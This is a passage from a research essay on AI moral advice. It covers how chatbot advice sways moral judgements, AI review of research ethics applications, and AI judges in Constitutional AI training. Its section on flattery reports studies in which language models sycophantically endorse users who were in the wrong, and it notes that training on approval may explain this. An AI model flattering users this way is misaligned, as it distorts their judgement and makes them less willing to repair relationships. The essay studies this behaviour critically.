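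The advice had a large effect in the pushing case. When ChatGPT's advice was for the sacrifice, 63% of participants thought it right to push the man, compared with 25% when the advice was against it. Calling the source a moral advisor made little difference to the effect.

Most participants did not notice that the advice had influenced them. When the researchers asked whether they would have made the same judgement without it, 80% said yes. But the judgements that participants said they would have made still depended on which answer they had happened to read, so many of them must have been mistaken. They were more willing to believe that the advice had swayed others, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

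To test whether ChatGPT's arguments were what persuaded people, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) ran a second experiment with 1,269 people, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They removed the arguments from half of the answers and left only the recommendation. The table shows how many people then thought it right to push the man.

| Advice | When it favoured pushing | When it opposed pushing |
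|---|---|---|
| From ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| From ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| From a "moral advisor", with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| From a "moral advisor", without reasons | 78% | 19% |

The reasons made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a dilemma is unpleasant and that people welcome any advice that gets them out of it. This is a problem for the view that an adviser respects other people's judgement by giving reasons, since these participants apparently did not need them. But the participants could not question the reasons, and their answers had no consequences. The daughter, who must live with her choice, might examine an argument more carefully.

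The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the first experiment, the researchers analysed only the 41% of participants who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was. The others had presumably paid less attention, so the advice may have influenced them less. Neither experiment included a group that received no advice, so we cannot say exactly how far each answer shifted people's views. By the time of the second paper, ChatGPT had also come to recognise the trolley problem reliably and no longer took sides.

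*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. The advice did not affect every kind of decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. People who were more afraid of making a mistake, as many who ask for advice are, were easier to influence, whether the advice came from ChatGPT or from an expert.

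### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

A model that is too eager to agree could do more harm than one that takes sides at random. Cheng and colleagues measured this tendency, called sycophancy, in 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several with downloadable weights. They counted the replies that explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do, and the replies that explicitly did not:

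endorsement rate = approving replies ÷ (approving replies + disapproving replies)

On average the models approved 49% more often than people did. One set of cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

These figures need some care because the formula leaves out replies that neither approved nor disapproved, which were the majority on general requests for advice. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the models could give only a verdict on the Reddit posts, so they could not say that a post's author was partly right. The people who replied were also mostly strangers with no friendship to protect, whereas the daughter's best friend might well take her side as readily as a chatbot would.

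The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of flattery. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's conduct as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as the opposite.

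| Experiment | How much more people thought they were in the right after flattery | How much less willing they were to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or machine-like replies | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined quarrel, with replies labelled as human or AI | 43% | 21% |
| Real quarrel, in a live chat | 25% | 10% |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, but only 50% did after a flattering one. Neither a friendly tone nor knowing that the reply came from an AI affected these judgements.

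One possible reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. This would be a serious fault in the daughter's case. A chatbot may be right to tell her that she has done more than enough, but she might then never ask her brother why he opposes the move.

However, the researchers compared approval only with disapproval, not with neutral advice. They had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. So we cannot tell how much of the difference arose because flattery made people less willing to apologise, and how much because criticism made them more willing. Nobody had established who was in the wrong in the quarrels discussed in the live chats. The critical model's replies blamed every user, including people who may have had nothing to apologise for, so some of these users may have come away with a less accurate view of their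 quarrel than the flattered users did.

The evidence is clearer that people liked being flattered. They rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and in two of the experiments were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described the flattering model as objective or honest.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. Those who talked to the flattering AI became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points narrower than with the neutral AI on a seven-point scale, a small effect that seemed to come largely from feeling understood rather than from feeling more certain. People who feel understood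 by a chatbot may stop asking their friends, who know the others involved and can disagree with them.

### Distrust of artificial advisers

People say they distrust moral advice from machines. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read about either human or AI advisers who faced dilemmas like the trolley cases. Every participant saw both utilitarian advice, which accepted harm to one person to save more, and advice that rejected such harm.

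Across the studies, people trusted AI advisers less than human ones. They also trusted both kinds less when the advice was utilitarian, and they expected an AI to be utilitarian. Even people who agreed with an AI's advice expected that in future they would disagree with it more often than with a human adviser. This result fits a worry about character, since agreeing with one answer did not convince people that the AI shared their values.

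The preference may depend on the case. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study that compared a warm chatbot with a more formal, competent one. People generally trusted the warm chatbot more when the stakes were low, but when the stakes were high they attributed more moral capacity to the competent one, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice. So people do not seem to hold utilitarian advice against an AI in every setting.

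But distrust does little to protect people from an AI's influence. In one of the flattery experiments, participants who thought a person had written the reply rated its quality and trustworthiness higher than those who thought an AI had, but the reply changed both groups' views of the quarrel by about the same amount. Krügel and colleagues similarly found that people attributed less moral authority to ChatGPT than to the "moral advisor" but followed it about as often. People's stated trust in a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how its advice will affect them.

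### Following the advice

Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied whether people follow advice from an AI system. They had 2,302 people in Britain talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, randomly assigning them to discuss either a problem with their health, career or relationships or, as a control, their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. In the control group, where the model had also offered suggestions, 60% said they had followed them.

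People were not much more cautious when the stakes were higher. More than 60% of those who received advice with serious or hard-to-reverse consequences followed it. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 74% to 78%.

The advice seems to have been mostly harmless. A separate program checked every message before participants saw it, and without this check only 22 people would have received anything potentially harmful. But the advice did not make people better off than a chat about hobbies did. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards, and by the follow-up the groups did not differ.

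The trial does not support the idea that people follow a model's advice because it improves their lives, but it does not prove that the advice was bad either. Good advice can make life harder for a while, and somebody who has finally told her brother the truth may feel worse three weeks later. The participants also reported on their own behaviour, and most of their problems were fairly minor.

*From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI in their relationships, found similarly mixed results. About half reported little or no effect on their relationships. The others said it had helped, for example by showing them the other side of a conflict, and they tended to use it less over time. One would want this from an adviser, but the people who learned something from the AI may simply have been quicker learners.

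In all these studies the person, not the model, made the decision. In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should always decide. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman defended human control. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

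Moral advice does not fall clearly on either side of Amodei's distinction. The daughter still makes the decision, and nobody has asked the model to carry out a task for her. But if three quarters of people in her position follow the same model's advice, the model greatly influences how families treat their parents, even though nobody gave it authority.

### A program trained by one hospital ethicist

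Clinical ethics offers a harder test, because consultants have to advise on real patients. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program meant to automate this work. A medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she recorded how strongly it satisfied or violated the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just. She also said which response was right overall. The program then searched for a rule that explained all of her verdicts, so that it could predict her verdict on a new case.

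The program MedEthEx had no moral experience, but its trainer did, and her verdicts presumably reflected some of what she had learned. Whether a program can acquire an adviser's experience this way depends on how much of it the verdicts contain. They would show that she gives great weight to a patient's refusal, but not what made her suspect that a particular patient had not understood the question.

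The program also could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, because every training case needed one right answer. Medical ethicists often disagree, so its advice was one person's opinion but appeared neutral.

In the case of the man with the gangrenous leg, a program like MedEthEx leaves someone else to decide how strongly operating would violate his autonomy. That depends on whether he can still decide for himself, which his wife and son dispute. A language model could go further by asking about this. To compare a language model with hospital consultants, researchers would have to let it question the people involved, because a written summary would already contain much of what a consultant has to find out.

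### What high ratings leave out

A rating measures how an answer seems to someone who has just read it, which can differ from how good the advice is. The experiments show several ways the two differ.

People rate the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. In Krügel and colleagues' second experiment, participants who followed the advice found the same text more plausible when it was attributed to ChatGPT than to a "moral advisor". Cheng and colleagues found that people also rate flattery highly. Flattery may influence experts too. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

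*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with the user and AI that avoided one. People felt better straight after talking to the first kind, but the advantage shrank with repeated conversations. After a month, there was no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health, so a rating collected after the first conversation would have been misleading.

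The most important thing the experiments leave out is that moral advice usually affects somebody who never sees it. If a chatbot persuades a daughter that her promise to her father, who has dementia, no longer counts, she may be relieved and give the answer five stars. But her father will live with the result, and whether the advice was right depends partly on him.

High ratings are still useful evidence, because an adviser whom people find cold or confusing will not help them much. GPT-4's good ratings came from strangers reading answers about someone else's problem. These readers had no reason to enjoy any flattery in the answers, so their ratings are better evidence than a user's rating of a reply about herself. They are evidence that a model can write a good explanation, but an adviser also has to find out what is going on and sometimes say something unwelcome.

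### Whether lack of experience explains the failures

Most of these failures have better explanations than the fact that a language model has never broken a promise or lost a friend.

ChatGPT's contradictory advice on the trolley problem probably had nothing to do with its lack of moral experience. Almost no human adviser has faced a runaway trolley, and philosophers are inconsistent about the problem too. Later versions of ChatGPT stopped taking sides without having gained any experience. People readily followed the advice, whether or not it came with reasons, but this mainly reflects how people respond to advice, since they did the same when they believed the adviser was human.

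Hearing only one side of a quarrel cannot fully explain why the models judged posters more favourably than Reddit readers did. The readers also had only the poster's account, and they still concluded that the poster was in the wrong, so the posts must have contained enough information to reach that verdict. One-sided accounts could still contribute to the models' flattery, since people usually make themselves look reasonable when they describe a quarrel, and a model cannot ask the other person.

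Training that rewards approval explains the pattern better. Developers adjust models partly according to what users like, and users like being told they are right. In the live experiment, a short instruction was enough to make GPT-4o stop approving of users, so its approval did not reflect an inability to criticise. But condemning everyone on instruction does not show that a model can tell who deserves it. None of these experiments varied how a model was trained, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

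Researchers could separate the explanations fairly easily by giving a model two versions of an account of the daughter's quarrel with her brother. Both versions would include both sides and the same facts, but the user would be the daughter in one and the brother in the other. If the model sides with the user each time, the explanation is sycophancy. If it is fair in both versions but sides with the daughter when it is given only her account, the problem is missing information, and a good adviser would ask for the brother's view.

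Lack of experience remains a plausible explanation for why the flattering replies so seldom considered the other person. Someone who has been the absent brother in such a quarrel may think of him without being prompted. But people with plenty of experience also flatter their friends, and the researchers had chosen or instructed the models behind these replies to approve. Finding out what experience contributes requires comparing advisers who differ in experience and in as little else as possible.

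### A trial of advisers with and without experience

Comparing a model with a human adviser would not settle the matter, because they differ in too many other ways. The trial needs two groups of human advisers as well. It could borrow its basic plan from Luettgau and colleagues, who randomly assigned the conversations and returned to the participants later, and run as follows:

1. Researchers recruit people who expect to decide within a few months whether to move a parent into a care home. Each writes down which way they are leaning and why.
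2. Chance determines whether a participant talks to an adviser who has made this decision for a parent, an adviser who has not but has spent years among carers, or a language model. A fourth group receives only written information about care homes.
3. The human advisers all have the same training and a similar amount of practice in advising. Everyone communicates in writing, for up to an hour, and may ask questions.
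4. Participants agree beforehand that their adviser may be a person or a model. At the end of the conversation they guess which, so that the researchers can check whether the guess affects their later answers.
5. After six weeks and again after a year, participants say what they decided, whether the adviser raised anything important that they would have missed, and what they now think was bad advice. They also rate from 0 to 10 how much the conversation helped them decide well.
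6. The researchers put similar questions to another close relative and, where possible, to the parent.

The main comparison is between the two groups of human advisers. Suppose that a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation in the one-year rating would be large enough to matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 392 families

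This assumes every family's result is independent, but some advisers will be better than others. If each adviser sees 20 families and differences between advisers account for 5% of the variation, the number of families needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group then needs about 765 families and 38 advisers. That is expensive but possible, since Luettgau and colleagues recruited about as many people as three such groups would need.

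If the experienced advisers did clearly better, talk would not have taught the others everything useful. The conversations would still be worth reading, because the experienced advisers might have asked different questions that others could learn to ask. If the two groups scored about the same, the researchers should conclude that fluency is enough only if they could rule out a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. A small trial that failed to find a difference would not show this.

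The model's result would then be easier to interpret. If the two human groups did equally well and the model did worse, the model would have some weakness other than a lack of this particular experience. If the model did as well as the experienced advisers, that would be strong evidence that advising on moving a parent does not require having moved one. Neither result would show that an adviser can do without moral experience altogether, because even the inexperienced human advisers would have kept and broken promises.

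The participants' later ratings would also be biased, since people who have made a hard choice like to think it was the right one. The researchers should therefore record the participants' reasons at the start and ask what the adviser had made them notice. The relative's answers would help show what a participant's rating leaves out. If the daughter is grateful for the advice after a year but her brother says nobody considered what their father wanted, her rating alone would have made the adviser look better than it was.

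## Research ethics review by committees and by language models

Unlike the daughter, who can ignore bad advice, researchers cannot begin a study that a research ethics committee has refused. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes how review works in England, where the Health Research Authority oversees 67 committees. Each has up to 18 members, who meet once a month and consider about six studies in four hours. They read an application and invite the researchers to answer questions. They can then approve or refuse the study, but most often they give a provisional opinion with a list of changes.

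### What a committee has to decide

The Health Research Authority gives its committees ten areas to consider, including a study's scientific value and the suitability of its staff. The hardest ethical questions usually concern risk and benefit, consent, and the choice of participants.

In the study of how people with dementia settle into a care home, asking a resident about her new room may remind her that she has lost her old one. The resident will probably gain nothing from the study, although later residents might. The committee has to decide whether that possible benefit justifies the risk of upsetting her.

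The review also has to check that people understand what they are agreeing to. A resident might agree on Monday and forget by Thursday that there is a study, so the researchers need a way to notice when she wants to stop.

The choice of participants also has to be fair. Including only people who can still consent for themselves would simplify the researchers' application, but the findings might not apply to people with more advanced dementia, who may find the move hardest. Committees disagree about such choices. When 20 committees reviewed a study of sleeping boxes for babies, some saw the inclusion of vulnerable young mothers as a problem, while others saw it as a necessary part of the research.

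### Who must sit on a committee

Americans call these committees institutional review boards. Under the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies carry out or support, each board needs at least five members from varied backgrounds. The section on *IRB membership* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires at least one member whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are not, and one who has no other connection with the institution. A board that regularly reviews research on people with impaired decision-making capacity must also consider including someone who has worked with them. For research involving prisoners, *Composition of Institutional Review Boards where prisoners are involved*, in the eCFR, requires a prisoner or a prisoners' representative on the board.

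In Britain, a third of the members of a National Health Service committee are lay people. According to *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, "lay" broadly means that they are not registered health professionals and that research is not their main professional interest.

SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, explained in its 2011 *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist* that, under the American rule, at least one member of a review board should not identify with the researchers whose work it reviews. Klitzman, in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, adds that outsiders presumably share more of the participants' concerns and are less likely to have a conflict of interest. Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*, quote an international guideline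 that goes further. It recommends that boards ideally include one or more members who have taken part in studies themselves, because this experience can supplement what professionals know.

These rules call for several kinds of experience on one committee, but no member needs to have them all. Some provisions also allow for a fluent outsider. A prisoners' representative can take the place of a prisoner, and the provision about patients with impaired capacity concerns people who have worked with them, not the patients themselves.

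The requirement for a non-scientist is harder to fit into Collins's account, because it treats a lack of immersion as an advantage. A committee chair told Klitzman that doctors know all the words in a consent form, so they find it very hard to read the form as someone with little schooling would. Fluency in the language of research makes a reviewer worse at this part of the job. A lay member who has attended meetings for eight years may have learned enough of that language to lose some of her advantage.

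### What lay members contribute

For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues observed 17 board meetings at large American medical research centres. Community members seldom led the review of an application. As assigned reviewers, they paid more attention to confidentiality than other reviewers did. They spoke up more about applications they had not been assigned, and concentrated there on what the consent form told participants. They seemed to offer a non-scientific view of the study more than to represent a community.

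Tumilty and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that lay members tend to concentrate on the consent form and rely on the scientists for the rest of the plan, while doctors and scientists often dominate the discussion. In a survey of 32 outside and non-scientist members that Klitzman cites, 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists. But many ordinary members say little, whatever their background. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) found that most contributions at eight leading American centres came from the chair and the members assigned to lead the review.

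How a committee describes a member's role may affect what that member says. One study in the review found that non-scientists on ethics boards thought of themselves as lacking expertise, while members of community advisory boards considered themselves experts on their own communities. A carer who joins the dementia committee as its non-scientist may therefore say less than one who joins as an expert on looking after a parent.

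However, people who belong to a group may not know much about its culture. One of Klitzman's interviewees described a board that had relied on an American Indian representative who turned out to know little about the culture.

None of this research shows whether committees make better decisions when lay members take part. Tumilty and colleagues also found no studies of what happens when committees include the perspectives of former research participants, as the international guideline recommends.

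### The same study before many committees

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same application to 12 British committees, whose members did not know it was a test. The trial concerned premature babies who need a blood transfusion. Some hospitals stop milk feeds during the transfusion and others continue them, and nobody knows which is better at preventing a serious gut disease. The researchers wanted to include every eligible baby unless the parents objected.

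Nine committees approved the trial, but three refused it because they considered this form of consent invalid. The researchers pointed out that hospitals did not ask for parents' consent to either way of feeding, and that requiring parents to opt in tends to produce a healthier sample. One committee that refused thought parents had to sign something so that they understood exactly what they were agreeing to. Both sides had a reasonable point, and more facts about the trial would probably not have settled the disagreement.

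Trace and Kolstoe compared the minutes of these meetings with those from two exercises in which committees knew that others were reviewing the same study. They sorted the committees' comments into themes and worked out what share of each committee's themes were common ones, which roughly half or more of the committees had raised. The last column of the table follows from the verdicts. For the feeding trial, the chance that two committees picked at random gave the same verdict is:

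(9 × 8 + 3 × 2) ÷ (12 × 11) ≈ 0.59

| Study | Verdicts | Average share of a committee's themes that were common ones | Chance that two committees gave the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine for urinary infections | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 23% | 49% |
| Sleeping boxes for babies | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 35% | 61% |
| Feeding premature babies | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 32% | 59% |

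The committees agreed even less about reasons than about verdicts. They raised 130 themes about the herbal medicine study, but only eight of these came up in more than half of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why some committees had refused the study and others had asked for changes.

These figures probably exaggerate the usual disagreement. The feeding trial was designed to include contested features, and the other two studies were unusual. The committees in the exercises also could not question the researchers, who might have reassured them. Many of the differences were minor, such as requests to reword an information sheet. Even so, the choice of committee can affect whether a family hears about a study.

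### Committee verdicts as an answer key

Counting how often a language model reaches the committee's decision on old applications is a flawed way to test it, as the feeding trial shows. A program that approved every application without reading it would have agreed with nine of the 12 committees, or 75%, which is higher than the 59% agreement between the committees themselves.

A model's verdict could also differ from a committee's and be right. Pooling the verdicts of many committees would reduce the effect of chance, but the majority may have been wrong about the parents' consent. And a model might reach the usual verdict for a bad reason, or miss a risk that the committee had also missed.

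The model would also often have less information than the committee. Eleven of the 12 committees asked for written replies before making a final decision, and the correspondence sometimes ran to several pages. A model given only the original application should perhaps ask for changes to some applications that the committee eventually approved.

A fairer test would be to put known faults into realistic applications and count how many the model finds. Experienced reviewers and people like the participants could then judge each of the model's other objections without knowing its source.

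### Models built for ethics review

*Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes building language models specifically for research ethics review. Developers would train such a model on the research ethics literature and on a particular committee's policies, minutes and past decisions, and the model could look up relevant documents. It could screen applications before review, write a preliminary report, check a proposed decision against earlier ones, and answer members' questions during a meeting. People would still make the final decisions.

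The proposal includes no trial, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues call for pilot studies. They describe an earlier test in which four general models reviewed seven cases. Each model found several ethical issues, but their reviews had important omissions.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that training on past decisions would partly make up for a model's lack of empathy, because people used empathy in making those decisions. But a model that learned from one of the three committees that refused the feeding trial would probably learn to refuse similar trials. Using it would make that committee's decisions more consistent with its past ones, including the mistaken ones. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that a model could repeat old blind spots, and recommend regular audits.

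No large study seems to have measured how often a model's verdicts agree with those of real committees on the same applications. Most tests cover only part of the review process. *EthicAlly* (2025) presents a prototype that helps researchers in the social sciences and humanities prepare applications, but its developers say they need more testing before they can make confident claims about its accuracy.

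A reviewer checks that the application is complete, spots risks, weighs them, and speaks for the people affected. A fluent reviewer without practical experience may be good at some of these tasks and poor at others.

### Checking that nothing is missing

The dementia committee has to check, for example, that the information sheet explains how to withdraw and who will hear the recordings. Models can already help with this. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot on the information sheets from six clinical trial applications, using 32 standard questions. Claude was the most accurate and found more departures from the official guidance.

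Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror*, ran a larger test. They trained a small model on about 41,000 questions and answers drawn from books, papers and regulations on ethics. Their system, Mirror, picks out the rules that might apply to an application, finds the relevant passages and asks the model whether the application breaks each rule. They tested it on 100 real applications in which experts had marked the violations. The scores are:

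recall = violations found ÷ all violations present

precision = correct warnings ÷ all warnings given

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 15% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 18% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 with Mirror's rules and passages | 63% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with Mirror's rules and passages | 46% | 85% |
| Mirror with its own trained model | 94% | 76% |

In a set of applications with 20 violations, GPT-4.1 alone would find about three and give about 11 false warnings. The full Mirror system would find about 19 and give about six false warnings.

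GPT-4.1 found four times as many violations once it had the rules and the relevant passages, which suggests it had missed many of them because it didn't know what to look for. Training on more text helped further. Neither improvement required experience of running or taking part in a study. However, the applications were mostly for standard life-science research, and newer general models might do considerably better unaided.

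### Spotting risks that no rule mentions

Mirror can also simulate a full committee, in which models play an ethicist, a lawyer, several scientists and a "social representative". They put their objections to another model, which plays the researcher. For this simulation, senior ethics experts wrote ten realistic proposals with hidden problems.

One proposal was to study an inherited disease in families. GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model raised the usual concerns about consent and privacy. Mirror's simulated geneticist also pointed out that the tests could reveal that a man was not a child's biological father. In another case, Mirror's review included a request for evidence that each herb in a traditional remedy was safe for the patients, while the other two models reported no major problem.

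These are useful objections, and a busy committee might miss them. But both are well-known kinds of risk, so a model could have learned them from the literature. Ding and colleagues present only these two cases in detail and give no overall success rate. The simulated researcher presumably knew only what was in the proposal, so it could hardly have answered questions about anything the proposal left out.

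In the dementia study, a fluent reviewer could probably predict that questions about home will upset some residents, since many carers have written about this. The reviewer would find it harder to foresee that the only quiet room for interviews is the one where residents see the doctor, and that some will be frightened as soon as they go in. Someone who works in the care home would know this, but an outsider would have to ask. Committees can ask the researchers such questions, so a fair test of a model should let it do the same.

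### Weighing the risks against the benefits

Nobody has shown that models can weigh a study's harms against its possible findings well, and committees provide no clear standard for judging them. In its rule-checking mode, Mirror decides whether an application complies with each rule, but compliance does not determine how much distress among residents the possible findings would justify. In its committee mode, Mirror records disagreements it cannot resolve. Recording them is honest, but a real committee still has to reach a decision.

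The models in *MoReBench* were also weaker at explaining how moral considerations weigh against one another than at avoiding harmful advice. People may not be reliable at this either. Tumilty and colleagues mention a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than American regulations would class them. The study does not show who was right, but it suggests that a committee of researchers may be too used to some risks.

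Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect models to be more useful for biomedical risks, such as a drug's known side effects, than for social ones, such as damage to someone's reputation, on which committees differ. Most of the risks in the dementia study are social. A model could still help by finding earlier decisions about similar distress and prompting the committee either to explain why this case is different or to reconsider.

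Members might accept the model's view without forming their own, as people in the experiments often did with a chatbot's moral advice. Members of the dementia committee should therefore write down their opinions before they read the model's report.

### Speaking for the people affected

Mirror's "social representative" is a model instructed to consider fairness, society and vulnerable groups. It has learned from what people have written, and it may have gaps like that of the therapist who did not know how a mirror can affect a patient's day. For example, a simulated resident might mention privacy but not object that the interviews take place during the one hour when her son can visit.

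Ding and colleagues did not compare the simulated representative's objections with those of real participants. In their two detailed examples, they credit the useful objections to simulated scientific specialists. So there is no evidence yet that a model can do the representative's job.

A resident who says she does not want a stranger in her room is exercising a right to refuse as well as giving the committee information. Even a very accurate simulation that predicts her objection gives the committee only the information. A carer on the committee cannot refuse for her either, but can press the objection in the meeting and vote against the study.

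Human committees do not take account of participants' views well at present. Most lay members do not see themselves as advocates for participants, and a committee may approve research on dementia without hearing from anyone who has it. A language model that reminds the committee of what care home residents have said elsewhere would be better than nothing. But the researchers could also visit a care home before they apply, show a few residents and their families the information sheet, and ask what they would dislike about taking part.

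## AI judges that grade other models on ethics

Researchers can reply to a research ethics committee's objections, but usually nobody replies to an AI judge. In the daughter's case, the judge would choose between the answer that recommends the move and the one that asks what her father was afraid of, and training would make the chatbot's later answers more like the one it chose.

### From written principles to a trained model

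Developers at first relied on people for such comparisons, and paid them to choose the better of two answers tens of thousands of times. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, handed part of this work to a model. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, still used people's choices to make their assistant helpful, but a judge model decided which answers were less harmful. The method has five steps:

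1. A model answers requests that are meant to provoke harmful replies. It then criticises each reply according to a written principle and rewrites it, and the researchers train an assistant on the rewritten replies.
2. The assistant writes two answers to each of many requests.
3. The judge reads the request, both answers and one of 16 principles, which a program picks at random. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge gives each answer a probability of being the better one.
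4. The researchers train another model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. It can then give a score to any single answer.
5. The assistant writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely.

The usual formula for turning scores into preferences is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the reward model's scores for answers A and B, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point more than B, and 90% if A scores 2.2 points more. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the judge's choices as closely as possible.

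The formula does not include the judge's reasons. Suppose the judge picks the answer that asks about the father's fears. The reward model receives the same information whether the judge picked that answer because it asks that question or because it is longer, so the model may learn to reward length.

Bai and colleagues also had the judge write out its reasoning before choosing. This made it better at recognising the less harmful answer, but its probabilities were then all close to 0 or 100%, and the assistant learned to give more extreme replies. To prevent this, they kept the judge's probabilities between 40 and 60%.

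People who compared the assistants found those trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human feedback. But too much training on AI feedback made the assistant harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Someone seeking advice would not learn much from such replies.

### Practice and theory in Anthropic's 2026 constitution

Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider group of people should work out better ones. Anthropic now uses a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say they generally prefer good values and judgement to strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. They keep a few absolute prohibitions. Besides using the constitution to rank responses, Anthropic has Claude write training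 data from it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that it is "less interested in Claude's ethical theorizing" than in whether Claude knows how to be ethical in a specific context (quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). People can try to be good without first settling the hard philosophical questions, and Anthropic hopes Claude can too. It wants people from many ethical traditions to recognise Claude as sensible, open-minded and skilled in practice.

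This is a reasonable aim for an adviser, since the daughter can get good advice from somebody who has no moral theory. But it makes the judge's work harder. A judge can apply a narrow rule by comparing each answer with the rule's wording, whereas a judge told to prefer the practically wise answer has to rely almost entirely on its own sense of what is wise.

Askell and colleagues compare relying on Claude's judgement with trusting senior professionals "to exercise judgment based on experience". But a senior nurse, unlike Claude, has seen how earlier decisions turned out and has had to answer for some of them. Askell and colleagues also argue that Claude is highly capable, which is a better reason to rely on its judgement, but this assumes that capability can substitute for the nurse's experience.

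### Grading a question that the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can grade answers to questions that they cannot answer themselves. They used 160 business and finance questions that experts had written for the study and 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered them, and analysts with degrees in finance marked the answers right or wrong. Five of the models then judged the same answers.

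The judges agreed with the analysts fairly well overall, but much less on questions they had got wrong themselves. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. When GPT-4o chose between two answers and had its own answer as a guide, its kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.14 on questions it had got wrong. An average over all questions can hide this weakness, because a good model gets most of them right.

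Giving the judges a correct answer written by a person largely solved the problem. With such an answer, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could judge better than the much larger GPT-4o. Answers by GPT-4o worked almost as well if people had confirmed they were correct. So the judges didn't need to be able to find the right answer themselves, as long as they were given it.

Unlike these questions, the daughter's question has no answer key, but part of the result probably still applies to it. A good answer to her depends partly on facts about dementia and care homes, and a judge that does not know those facts cannot tell when an answer gets them wrong. Carers could write the facts down for the judge. But nobody can confirm how much the promise should count against her health, so we cannot even tell which moral questions a judge can answer.

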